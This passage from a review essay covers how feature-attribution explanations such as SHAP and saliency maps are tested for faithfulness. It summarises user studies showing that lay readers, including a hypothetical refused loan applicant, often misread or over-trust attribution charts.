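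A more recent paper, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), calls an attribution faithful only if its scores predict the effects of a stated set of input changes, within a stated tolerance, and the model was trained on inputs changed in those ways. To check an attribution by deleting words, for example, the developer would have to train the model on texts with words missing. This seems the cleanest way to avoid testing a model on inputs unlike those it was trained on, but it doesn't help with models that are already in use.

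### Scrambling the model

A cruder test, which doesn't require deleting anything, is to destroy what a model has learned and check whether its explanation changes. If the explanation describes what the model learned, it should change. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried this on image networks in two ways.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes two tests. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and redraws the saliency map at each stage. The second shuffles the labels in the training data and trains a network to memorise them, then compares its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. The network trained on shuffled labels matched them for more than 95% of the training images but did no better than chance on new ones.

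Plain gradient maps changed substantially in both tests, as did maps from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients while passing back through the network, produced nearly the same map whether the weights were trained or random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without using a trained model.

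With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several layers had lost their trained weights, because the method multiplies the gradient by the input and so carries over shapes from the picture. But the signs of the scores became unrelated to the original ones almost immediately. Someone comparing the maps by eye could easily have concluded that little had changed.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that these results for guided backpropagation depend on the data. In its tasks, each picture contained more than one object, but only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted that object, and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network. The data probably matters because almost any map will highlight the object in a picture that contains only one.

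Failing a scrambling test is a serious warning, but passing one is weak evidence that a method's explanations are correct. Passing shows only that the explanations depend on the model in some way, and the same method with every sign reversed will also pass.

### Models with a known answer

Another approach is to build the task so that the tester knows in advance what the explanation should contain, as with the pictures of several objects. Ribeiro and colleagues did this when they deliberately trained a classifier to recognise snow. *XAI-Units* (2025) turns the idea into a benchmark modelled on unit tests in software engineering, which check small parts of a program against known results. It notes that other measures give only a rough indication of how methods compare, because the correct attributions for real models are not known.

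Even a fully known model may not have a single correct attribution, because the model alone does not determine how to split an interaction between features. The correct attribution is clear when features do not interact, or when the model ignores a feature, which should then receive zero. Conditional SHAP would fail the second check, because it gave rent an attribution of −10 in a model that never used rent. Its defenders would reply that zero is the wrong expected answer, because they wanted to know what rent reveals about the applicant's score. A method that succeeds on a small constructed model may still fail on a large one.

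### The impossibility theorem

A bank's attributions might pass all these tests and still mislead the applicant about what to change. Bilodeau and colleagues proved a general result about this problem for attribution methods with two properties.

A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the output for the case minus the average output over the reference cases,

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}[f(X)],$$

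where $\mu$ is the distribution of reference cases. A method is *linear* if it treats separate parts of a model separately. When the model is a sum of one-feature parts, $f(x) = f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots$, each feature must get the score it would get if its own part were the whole model. The parts themselves can be curves of any shape. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

The theorem concerns how the output behaves when one feature varies within some range around its present value. Take any two possible behaviours, such as rising and falling. Someone who sees only the attribution scores has to decide which of the two the model shows. Let the *sensitivity* of their decision rule be the chance that it detects a falling model, and its *specificity* the chance that it correctly leaves a rising model alone, each taken for the least favourable model of its kind. Then, for any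 complete and linear method,

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1.$$

Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½ = 1, so no rule based on the scores is guaranteed to do better than that. The theorem assumes that some of the reference cases lie outside the range in question and that the family of possible models is flexible enough to bend there. Moderate-sized neural networks meet the second condition.

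The open-accounts example shows how the proof works. Suppose half of the reference applicants have ten accounts, and the rest are split evenly among two, three and four. The number of accounts does not interact with any other feature, so the two properties together require the score to equal the applicant's own points minus the average points. Here are three possible models, with the score each would give an applicant with three accounts.

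| | Points for 2 | Points for 3 | Points for 4 | Points for 10 | Average | Score at 3 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 15 | 20 | 5 | 10 | +5 |
| Model B | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 10 | +5 |
| Model C | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 20 | −5 |

She gains 5 points by opening an account under model A and loses 5 under model B, yet her attribution score is the same under both. Models A and C treat her and everyone near her identically, but they give her opposite attribution scores because they differ in how they treat people with ten accounts. One can produce any attribution score by changing the model's outputs far from her, without changing the part of the model she wants to know about. The general proof uses the same method with continuous features.

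SHAP satisfies both conditions in the result, and satisfying them makes it unreliable for this purpose. Sarpong and Commey therefore misstate the result when they summarise it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable conditions at once.

Bilodeau and colleagues give two reasons to think the failures extend beyond the worst case covered by the theorem. First, they prove that in one very simple family of curves with a randomly chosen coefficient, a complete and linear score has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time. Second, they ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten neural networks for each. They tested whether the scores showed which direction of change in a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. They found the true answers by moving the feature up and down by as much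 as 10% of its range and recording the output. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, LIME and a smoothed version of gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images no method clearly beat guessing.

The experiments make the objection hard to sustain for neural networks, but they provide less evidence about the simpler models that banks may use. The theorem does not apply if the model is known to be linear. It also does not rule out using the plain gradient, which reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to sufficiently small changes in a feature. The −11 can still be a correct SHAP value, but the theorem means that readers cannot use it to tell which way to change the feature, or whether changing it would matter, unless they know more about the model.

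Bilodeau and colleagues advise defining the task precisely and then querying the model directly. Suppose someone wants to know whether changing a feature by up to 5% can change the output by more than 1%. If the output never changes faster than the input, their formula gives each randomly chosen trial at least a 40% chance of revealing such an effect. Five trials would find it with a probability of at least $1 - 0.6^5$, or about 92%. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, and they estimate roughly 20,000 for ten features. A bank could run that many in moments, but an outside auditor would need access to the model.

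### When two explanations disagree

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies, all of whom used attribution methods such as LIME and SHAP in their daily work. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 said they had often found disagreement between the explanations.

Almost all of them (24) accepted that the raw numbers from different methods are not comparable, but they expected the methods to agree on the top features, their order and the direction of each contribution. Krishna and colleagues turned these expectations into six measures, including the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common. For the loan applicant's two SHAP charts, the share is 0 if $k$ is 1, because their top features differ, and 1 if $k$ is 2, because there are only two features. The researchers found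 that disagreement was common in experiments with six methods, four real datasets and eight predictive models.

They then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists online and asked which one they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, the participant either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve the conflict. The groups were small and the study dates from 2022, so the percentage may not hold today. But these were professionals, and the faithfulness tests they might have used can conflict as well.

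One interviewee had seen an explanation in which bankruptcy counted towards a loan denial, and another in which it counted against denial. The interviewee said that the prediction could be trusted with the first explanation but not the second, which is a judgement of the explanations' plausibility rather than their faithfulness to the model.

People who control a model or its explanations can also make the attributions look innocuous when the model is not.

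### Language models

Much recent work on attribution concerns large language models, which generate an answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token depends on all the text before it, so explaining a whole answer requires a separate set of scores for every token, covering the prompt and the part of the answer before that token.

Many outsiders cannot compute these scores in the usual ways. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) notes that gradients and other internal quantities are unavailable for models offered only through an online interface. Outsiders can still delete words and rerun the model, but this is too expensive for long outputs. They can also ask the model to explain itself, but it will produce a justification of its answer, which may not identify the parts of the prompt that influenced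 it.

The tests have had problems too. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, examined a popular keep-only test that retains each word with a probability equal to its attribution score. This favors methods that give every word a high score, because more of the text is kept. On film reviews, random scores beat every established method in the comparison. They kept 80 words on average and got a result of 0.132, compared with 18 words and 0.089 for integrated gradients.

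Huang and Chan corrected this by making all methods keep the same expected number of words. Random scores then came last on average in the keep-only test for both language models they tested, Llama and Mistral, but no method was clearly best. Most methods beat random scores only when more than half of the words remained, which is discouraging for someone reading a coloured prompt, because readers notice the few brightest words first. Huang and Chan cannot say whether the methods rank the words badly or the models need the context. In the matching deletion test, their own new method had the best average for both models, but on Mistral it only slightly beat random scores (0.520 against 0.499).

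Researchers in this field often introduce a method together with a favourable test result. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025), which traces influence through a model's intermediate steps as well as the prompt, reports that its approach won all 40 comparisons on two datasets, with an average improvement of 11%. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compares methods on six language models, but with only seven prompts. Huang and Chan "delete" a word by replacing its internal representation with zeros, as does *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026). Given what Picard and colleagues found with images, results like these need repeating with replacements other than zeros before anyone relies on the rankings.

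In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used attribution to try to diagnose real mistakes. They collected 926 failures of small language models on four benchmarks, covering instructions, mathematics, programming and long multi-step tasks. For each failure, they looked for the token at which the answer first went wrong and an alternative that would have corrected it. They then attributed the model's preference for the wrong token over the right one, using the right token as the reference. This comparison poses an unusually clear question, but only about a fifth of the failures yielded such a pair, and the scores gave useful clues in only some of those cases. The prompts for the multi-step tasks averaged more than 12,000 tokens, and few readers could take in a chart with a bar for each token.

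Other researchers have applied attribution to features inside a language model instead of the words in its prompt. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP scores for 116 such features with the effects of altering each feature directly. In its linear set-up, the sizes of the scores and the sizes of the effects had a correlation of 0.26, which is modest but unlikely to be chance. The correlation for the direction of the effects was −0.05, indistinguishable from zero. The weights of a simple linear classifier did better on direction, with a correlation of 0.41.

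## How is a reader's understanding measured?

A chart can pass every faithfulness test and still leave its readers with a false idea of the model, so researchers also have to test people. The table orders five kinds of measure by how much they require of the reader, and gives a sample question for each about the loan applicant, whose chart shows −11 for income and −9 for missed payments.

| Measure | Sample question | What counts as correct |
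|---|---|---|
| Self-rated clarity | Is this chart easy to understand? | Nothing, since it is an opinion |
| Reading the display | Which feature lowered her score the most? | Income |
| Predicting the model | What would the model give someone with her income and an ordinary payment record? | About 44 |
| Spotting an error | Is there a fault in this model? | Yes, if the tester has planted one |
| Deciding better | Would you lend to her? | Being right more often than people who had no chart |

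A reader can pass any of these tests and fail the next. She may call the chart perfectly clear but take the longer bar for the stronger point in her favour. She may correctly pick income as the largest deduction, but then predict that the score would rise from 30 to 39 without the missed payments, because they took off 9 points, when the model would return 44. A reader who has learned the model's formula will predict 44, but she won't know from the formula that the bank trained the model on faulty records. A reader who does find a fault, such as the 20 points deducted for applying at three in the morning, still has to work out whether the applicant is a good risk.

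A reader who passes a harder test may still fail an easier one. An experienced loan officer, for example, may decide well without looking at the chart. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) point out in *Explanation Navigator* that tests of prediction, error-spotting and decision-making don't directly show whether people understand the explanation itself.

### Asking people whether they understood

Ratings are the easiest measure to collect. Participants typically rate from 1 to 7 how strongly they agree that an explanation is easy to understand. *ContextualSHAP* (2025), which adds generated text to SHAP charts, draws on an earlier survey of this kind. People rated a chart with a ChatGPT summary above a chart alone, and the paper concludes that the combination significantly improved comprehension. But the survey recorded only how well people thought they had understood, and a fluent summary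 could raise that rating even if it were wrong.

Experiments with deliberately useless explanations give more reason to doubt that satisfaction ratings measure understanding. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), people solved puzzles with an AI agent that gave them either usable explanations or "placebic" ones, which sound like explanations but don't help. People with usable explanations maintained or improved their scores but were not significantly more satisfied than the placebic group. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) likewise found better performance without a significant rise in satisfaction. People who performed well gave higher ratings whichever explanation they received, so the ratings partly reflected how well the task had gone. Neither paper tested attribution charts.

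### Questions the chart cannot answer

Questions with right answers avoid this problem, but if the chart answers every question, the quiz won't catch readers who see answers that are not there. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, therefore gave people statements to mark as true, false or "cannot infer from the explanation". Each explanation had two statements, one that the display settled and one that it left open. For example, a chart of feature importance for a disease-risk model shows which measurement matters most to the model overall, but not whether a higher body-mass index raises the predicted risk, because its bars show only how much each measurement matters.

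The models in the study were all simple enough to inspect directly, which guaranteed that the explanations were faithful. A participant's misunderstanding therefore could not have come from an explanation that misrepresented the model.

*Explanation Navigator* applies the same format to credit decisions. Participants saw either a SHAP bar chart or a curve showing how the output changes as one feature varies. They answered five questions about each of two applicants and could always choose "cannot tell from this explanation". Here are the five kinds of question, adapted to the loan applicant.

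| Question | From the bar chart | From the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Which two features affected her score most? | Answerable | Cannot tell |
| Did her income count for or against her? | Answerable | Cannot tell |
| If only her income rose, would her score rise? | Cannot tell | Answerable |
| Which single change would bring her score to 50? | Cannot tell | Answerable |
| Is income the most important feature for all applicants? | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |

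Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi score the answerable and unanswerable questions separately as well as together. The separate scores are necessary because six of the ten questions are unanswerable, so someone who ticked "cannot tell" throughout would get 60% overall without reading any of the bars.

The third question shows how strict the test is. A reader who answers yes from general knowledge about banks is probably right about the model, but the answer counts as wrong for the bar chart. That standard seems right if someone will use the chart as evidence, for instance in a complaint.

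The test is also lenient because participants can guess from the extra option that some questions have no answer, a hint that a refused applicant doesn't get. None of the five questions tests whether participants know whom the chart compares the applicant with, so a participant could get all ten right without knowing that the bars depend on a reference.

### Predicting the model's output

In a prediction test, participants study explanations and then predict the model's output for a given case. They can also answer correctly by using common sense, since most people would guess that a bank's model rates a richer applicant with no missed payments higher. The test therefore needs a control condition in which people make the same predictions without the explanation.

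Some tests called "forward simulation" measure something other than whether people can predict a model's output. *MorphoSHAP* (2026), which introduces a new way of highlighting regions of an image, reports one in which 43 participants saw only the part of a photograph that an explanation had kept, and guessed what the object was. They were right 89.7% of the time with the new method and 91.7% with Grad-CAM, although they chose the new method as the most interpretable in 60.1% of trials.

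One task tests whether people can recognise an object from the part of the image that an explanation highlights. In the experiment with wolves and huskies, the useful explanations highlighted snow, and nobody could guess "wolf" from a patch of snow. A heatmap that outlined the animal would have done much better on this test, but it would have hidden the model's reliance on snow.

### A chart of random numbers

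People may do better with a chart than without one simply because having it makes them look longer or feel surer, rather than because of the information in it. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) controlled for this by giving some participants a placebo, as in a drug trial.

In one study, researchers recruited 796 people on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In each of ten rounds, participants saw two algorithms' predictions of the nightly price of the same Airbnb listing, with a bar chart of the features that each algorithm supposedly relied on. They had to pick the algorithm that would be more accurate on new listings. One algorithm had learned from listings in New York and the other from listings in Los Angeles. The new listings were all in New York, so the New York algorithm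 was the correct choice.

Each participant saw bars from only one source: SHAP, a simple regression model (ridge or lasso), or a random number generator. All the charts had the same style. Some participants worked with 19 features and others with 27. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

| Source of the bars | 19 features | 27 features | Both sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 52.6 | 69.5 | 61.6 |
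| Lasso | 54.1 | 54.3 | 54.2 |
| Ridge | 55.1 | 46.7 | 50.9 |
| Random numbers | 49.5 | 60.2 | 54.8 |

SHAP's advantage is smaller when compared with random bars, which carry no information, than with a coin toss. On the larger set, people scored 69.5% with SHAP bars and 60.2% with random bars, a difference of about 9 points. On the smaller set, the difference was only 3 points. People who saw ridge bars for the larger set scored 13.5 points lower than those who saw random bars. Dinu and colleagues conclude that attributions were of marginal use in this task and sometimes led to worse decisions.

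Random bars contain no information, so they can't explain the 60.2%. The screen also showed each algorithm's error on the listing. Picking the algorithm with the smaller error gave the correct answer in six of the ten rounds with the larger set and five of ten with the smaller one, which almost exactly matches the results for random bars. Dinu and colleagues speculate that participants used this shortcut even though the instructions warned against it, and say the explanation needs its own experiment. The close match makes it plausible. Without the placebo group, the shortcut's results would probably have been attributed to SHAP.

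The comparison between SHAP and the simpler methods is less convincing because the underlying algorithms differed as well as the bars. On the larger set, the accuracy of the New York and Los Angeles algorithms differed by 0.36 in the SHAP condition but only 0.14 in the ridge condition, so people with SHAP bars had a larger difference to detect. On the smaller set, the two ridge algorithms scored 0.448 and 0.440, so there was little difference to detect.

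### Heatmaps and their automatic scores

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested how well 320 lay people, recruited through the website Prolific, could judge individual outputs of an image model. Participants saw a photograph, the model's label for it and the model's confidence, and said whether the label was right. Some saw nothing else. Others also saw a heatmap from one of two attribution methods, Grad-CAM or extremal perturbation, the second of which searches for the small set of pixels that best supports the label. Another group also saw the three most similar training images with the same label.

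Another group saw heatmaps from a program that marks the most noticeable object in a picture without using the image model. These heatmaps served as a kind of placebo because they contained no information about the model.

About half of the participants judged varied photographs from ImageNet, a large collection that includes many everyday objects, and the rest judged photographs of dog breeds. The model had labelled some photographs correctly and made ordinary mistakes on others, and the researchers had subtly altered a third group to fool it. They reported participants' average accuracy as a percentage.

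| Shown besides the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal perturbation heatmap | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Conspicuous-object heatmap | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, the three kinds of heatmap did not differ significantly, so there is no sign that information about the model made the real heatmaps more useful. Similar images did best. On dog breeds, extremal perturbation and similar images made people significantly less accurate than they were with no explanation.

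Heatmaps helped somewhat more on unaltered photographs once the results were weighted by how often each kind of case occurs in practice. On ImageNet, automatically accepting labels above a confidence threshold was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the confidence were right 84.8% of the time, and people who saw heatmaps were right up to 88.8% of the time. But the conspicuous-object heatmaps also brought a gain. Nguyen and colleagues observe that heatmaps often highlight the main object whether or not the label is right, which gives a reader little help in catching a mistake.

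Researchers often rank heatmap methods by automatic scores instead of testing people. Three common scores measure how well the highlighted area matches a box a person drew around the object. Nguyen and colleagues compared these scores with how accurately participants judged the same images. The highest correlation was 0.22, for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, so the score accounted for about 5% of the variation in accuracy. For Grad-CAM on dog images and extremal perturbation on both image sets, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07.

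This is good evidence against using those three scores in place of user studies. The scores measure overlap with a hand-drawn box, which reflects plausibility, so the finding doesn't extend to deletion tests and other measures of faithfulness. The comparison also used only photographs that the model had labelled correctly, so it doesn't show whether a heatmap with a better score helps people notice when the model is wrong.

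### Lending decisions

*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) describes the experiment closest to the applicant's case. After eight practice rounds with feedback, 288 people each accepted or rejected eight loan requests. One group decided without help from a model. The other groups saw a model's recommendation, its confidence and its general accuracy, with either no explanation or one of four kinds: SHAP bars, similar applicants, an if-then rule, or counterfactuals.

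Cau and Spano expected SHAP bars to produce the most accurate decisions. The estimated effect was positive but missed their significance threshold (p = 0.035), which they had set at 0.01 because they were testing several hypotheses. Counterfactuals also missed it (p = 0.015). In the abstract, they nevertheless credit counterfactuals with improving accuracy, but that claim depends on a later exploratory analysis. It seems fairer to say that the study did not establish a gain from either kind of explanation and could not rule out a modest one.

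Cau and Spano's participants found the counterfactuals significantly harder to understand than the SHAP bars, but there was no sign that they made worse decisions with the counterfactuals. Cau and Spano connect this with *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), which found that people's preferences do not necessarily predict their performance. How much participants enjoyed hard thinking, measured with a six-item questionnaire, also made no significant difference to their accuracy.

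The model was right on five of the eight loans, so anyone who always followed it would have scored 62.5%. Participants averaged about 52%. The results for individual loans are more informative than the averages. On one loan, 56% of participants rejected correct advice that came with low confidence, and on another, 85% accepted wrong advice that came with high confidence.

If the model had been right on seven of the eight loans, the same deference would have looked like good judgement. Nguyen and colleagues describe earlier research on text in which explanations improved joint accuracy by making people more likely to accept the model's decision, right or wrong. A study of decision quality therefore needs to report separately how people did when the model was right and when it was wrong.

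The results also depend on which answers count as correct. In Cau and Spano's study, a decision was correct if it matched the one recorded for that loan request in a public dataset. The dataset recorded whether the request was accepted or rejected, not whether the loan was repaid. If the original lender had treated some applicants unfairly, a participant who made the same unfair decisions would have been marked correct.

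### Who takes these tests

Most participants in these experiments were lay people doing paid tasks online. Those in Cau and Spano's study rated their experience of approving loans at 1.8 out of 5 on average. The researchers describe the task as high-stakes because each correct decision earned a bonus of 12 pence, up to 96 pence in total. Lay participants are a reasonable stand-in for refused applicants, many of whom know just as little about lending, but a poor one for loan officers or regulators. Refused applicants, however, have more reason to study their charts.

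Professionals would not necessarily do better with the same charts. They might notice an odd feature that a novice would miss, or know the subject so well that the chart adds nothing. Nguyen and colleagues' results suggest that familiarity with the subject makes a large difference. People with heatmaps did better than the model alone on unaltered ImageNet photographs, but worse on dog breeds, which most lay people don't know well. Nguyen and colleagues also gave the ImageNet test to 11 machine-learning researchers. The five with Grad-CAM averaged 68.0% and the six with similar images averaged 76.7%. Lay people also scored higher with similar images than with Grad-CAM, but the groups of researchers were too small to support a firm conclusion.

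Even for lay people, the results may depend on the examples. In Dinu and colleagues' analysis, differences between the ten listings were larger than almost every other effect, including most effects of explanation type. A repeat with ten other listings might rank the methods differently. Dinu and colleagues also note that they measured only whether a novice can tell from ranked features which of two models is more accurate.

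These tasks also differ from the work of an ethicist or a regulator, who must judge whether a practice is acceptable without an answer key. Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2023) came closer to studying that kind of judgement in *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making*. They met 30 people individually and explained a system designed to sort Austrian jobseekers by their chances of finding work. Participants then described the system in their own words, worked through tasks and discussed whether the system was fair.

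Schmude and colleagues checked participants' interview answers for six signs of understanding from educational research: explaining, interpreting, applying, taking perspective, empathising and reflecting on oneself. Participants could argue about the system's fairness, but the detail and reasoning in their arguments varied with how well they had understood the system. Interviews like these can reveal misunderstandings that quiz writers did not anticipate. However, the explanation was a flowchart of the whole decision process, not a set of attribution scores. Everyone also received it in some form, so the study cannot show how well people would have argued without it.

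## What do lay readers get wrong?

Most lay readers can pick out the longest bar in a simple chart. They make mistakes much more often when they want to know something the bars do not show, or when they have to apply what they read to a new case.

### Reading beyond what is shown

A refused applicant who sees a bar labelled "income, −11" may conclude that a higher income would raise her score, but the bar doesn't establish that. Xuan and colleagues measured how often people draw such conclusions by asking them to mark statements about disease-risk models as true, false or "cannot infer from the explanation".

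The 200 participants lived in the United Kingdom and took part online. Of these, 79% had little or no knowledge of machine-learning algorithms. About half saw explanations of a logistic regression, which multiplies seven measurements, such as glucose and body-mass index, by fixed weights and turns the total into a probability. The others saw explanations of a decision tree, a branching series of questions that used only three of the measurements. Everyone saw four kinds of explanation:

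- a bar chart of how much each measurement matters to the model overall
- a map of how one person's result changes as two measurements vary and the rest stay fixed
- a counterfactual, in the form of a sentence naming the smallest change that would reverse one person's result
- the model itself, as a formula or a tree

Each explanation was about a new disease and a new patient, so that participants could not use what they had learned from the previous one. The table shows how many participants judged the displayed information correctly and how many recognised that the other statement had no answer.

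| Explanation | Read the displayed information correctly | Recognised what it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Bar chart | 68% | about 20% |
| Map | 85% | about 24% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

The figures marked "about" follow from the 39% and the paper's regression coefficients. Only about one in five people shown the bar chart recognised that it didn't give enough information to judge the second statement, although guessing at random among the three options would have been right a third of the time. "Cannot infer" was the correct answer for four of the eight statements each person judged, but people chose it fewer than two times on average.

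Unlike the loan applicant's chart, this one has no plus or minus signs. Participants could not tell from it whether some statements were true, including one that increasing someone's body-mass index and insulin would increase the predicted risk of diabetes. They may have inferred the direction from what they already believed about diabetes.

Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. On questions about the displayed information, those who answered correctly were more confident than those who answered incorrectly. But on the statement that the bar chart didn't give enough information to judge, those who wrongly marked it true or false were significantly more confident than those who correctly chose "cannot infer". The same was true for people who saw the model itself, but the difference was not significant for maps or counterfactuals.

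Part of this pattern may come from the wording of the third option. Someone who isn't sure might tick "cannot infer" to mean "I don't know", which would make the people with the right answer look less confident. Xuan and colleagues found that the least confident participants chose "cannot infer" only slightly more often than average (1.95 times against 1.88), so the wording probably doesn't explain the whole difference, though it could explain some of it.

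Newer work supports the main result. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan and colleagues interviewed people about explanations that included local attribution charts like the loan applicant's. Interviewees often understood the ranking of the features and the direction of each contribution. When they wanted to know more, they made an assumption about how the explanation worked and derived an answer from it, rarely concluding that the chart did not contain the answer. One interviewee saw three features with negative contributions and reasoned "so their values were low and we need to increase them". The loan applicant's bar for open accounts was negative because she had too many, so this reasoning would wrongly advise her to increase the number from seven.

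### Do clearer explanations mislead more?

Xuan and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that explanations people find easy to understand are also more likely to mislead them. Their experimental results seem at first to support this, since people read the map and the bar chart best but were least likely to recognise the limits of those two.

The best evidence for the claim comes from comparing the map with the counterfactual. In the decision-tree version, both came with the statement that body-mass index and glucose were the most influential of the seven measurements for this person. Neither explanation shows whether that statement is true. Far more people could read the map than the counterfactual, but significantly fewer recognised that the map didn't settle the statement.

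The other comparisons give less support to the idea that clarity misleads people. People read the bar chart and the map much better than a formula or a tree, but neither display differed significantly from the model itself in how well people recognised what was left open. The bar chart did significantly worse than the counterfactual on this measure. People found the counterfactual and the model itself about equally hard to read, so if clarity were what misled them, they should have recognised the limits of both about equally often. They recognised the limits of the counterfactual significantly more often. They also read the map significantly better than the bar chart, but there was no sign that the map misled them more.

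The bar chart and the counterfactual also had different open statements, and only one each. More people will have an opinion on whether a higher body-mass index raises the risk of diabetes than on which two of seven measurements most influenced a computer's output. The bar chart may therefore have done badly partly because its statement was easier to answer from general knowledge.

Differences between participants also do not support the claim that an explanation's clarity causes readers to read too much into it. How well participants read the displayed information was not significantly related to how well they recognised what was missing. Participants with more education scored slightly better on both. It seems safer to conclude only that clarity does not protect readers from reading too much into an explanation.

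Participants rated the map and the bar chart easier to understand than the other two explanations. A bank that tested several designs on its customers and kept the one they found easiest might well choose a bar chart, even though most of those customers would not know what it left out.

### Generalising from a few cases

The loan applicant might conclude from her chart that the bank's model always gives income the most weight. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) studied how people form general rules like this one. They asked participants to infer how a whole model behaved from SHAP explanations of single cases.

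Participants imagined they were private lenders on an online platform. They saw a table of 16 loan requests with the model's estimate of each borrower's risk of default. SHAP values coloured the cells, red where a detail about the borrower raised the estimate and blue where it lowered it, with deeper shades for larger effects. The SHAP values were measured from a reference of 32%, the share of requests in the data that had ended in default. In one row, having three or more dependents lowered the estimate by 7 percentage points. The model was a random forest, which combined the votes of 100 decision trees using seven features.

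These readers had advantages over a refused applicant. They could load another 16 requests as often as they liked, and they could invent a borrower and change one detail at a time. Six of them thought aloud as they worked.

One of the six lay readers decided early on that credit history determined the prediction regardless of the other features, then loaded more requests and found a borrower who broke the rule. Some remembered only part of a pattern, such as self-employed people in rural areas being high risk, and missed that another feature, such as gender, also played a part. Others assumed that a feature always pushes the estimate in the same direction, so that two dependents must have the same effect as one, only stronger. When a case did not fit, they judged the AI's behaviour illogical. All six noticed that features interact, but they often over- or underestimated how much, and some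 said they could not tell when an unusual case justified a general conclusion.

Six people from one university's mailing list cannot show how common these mistakes are, but their protocols show that readers discover them by seeing more cases. The applicant has only one chart, so she has no second case that could contradict her rule.

People can also make the opposite mistake. The bar chart in the disease-risk experiment described the model as a whole, but many participants used it to judge how a change would affect a person's predicted risk.

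### Overrating one's own understanding

Psychologists have known since the early 2000s that people think they understand how everyday things such as bicycles work until somebody asks them to explain how. They call this the illusion of explanatory depth. Chromik and colleagues tested whether SHAP explanations produce the same illusion.

A researcher guided 40 participants through the study by video call, and another 107, all with university degrees, worked alone online. Both groups rated their understanding of the model several times on a scale from 1 to 7. A 4 meant they thought they understood the relative importance of the features, and a 7 meant they thought they also understood the effect of individual values and possible interactions. The table shows the average ratings.

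| Stage | Guided (40 people) | Online (107 people) |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the SHAP table | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After predicting the model's output | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The test had eight questions. Six asked for the model's estimate of a borrower's risk, to the nearest fifth of the scale, and two asked which of three borrowers had the highest or lowest risk. Guided participants got 2.85 right on average and online participants 2.66, compared with 1.86 for random guessing. Both groups had learned something, but much less than their ratings suggested.

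Participants in both groups rated their understanding slightly higher while applying it in the test, and sharply lower only after they saw how they had done. In the guided group, 19 of the 40 had already lowered their rating after writing an explanation of 50 to 100 words, but this step had no such effect in the online group. The guided participants had also put in more effort, exploring the table for almost ten minutes on average, compared with less than four for the online group. By the end, 63% of the guided group and 72% of the online group rated their understanding lower than they had after exploring the explanations.

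Not all of this overconfidence came from the SHAP values. The online participants rated their understanding at 4.33 when they had seen only a table of borrowers and predictions, and the explanations added 0.42. The study had no control condition in which people took the same test without SHAP values, so it does not show whether the explanations helped them predict the model's behavior. Nearly anyone would rate their understanding lower after scoring under three out of eight. It is more worrying that neither using the explanations nor struggling with the test questions made participants realize how little they understood before they saw their scores.

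An applicant refused by a bank never gets the test results. She might read her feature-attribution chart, decide what to change and act on it for a year before learning from the bank's next decision that she had misunderstood the chart.

A more recent study suggests the opposite. Ngai, Bradbury and Homm (2026), in *Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction*, showed 15 people an interface that estimates the risk of type 2 diabetes. The interface compared a sample patient's risk with the population average and used a waterfall chart to show which features accounted for the difference. Participants imagined that the data were their own and could change the patient's age, weight and smoking status. They rated how well they understood each part of the interface, and the researchers then scored their actual understanding from interviews.

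Of the nine participants whose two scores were compared, six understood the risk estimate and the charts better than they had thought, and eight understood the effects of changing the inputs better than they had thought. Ngai and colleagues conclude that people do not always overestimate their understanding of medical results, and suggest that whether they do may depend on the interface and how simple its claims are.

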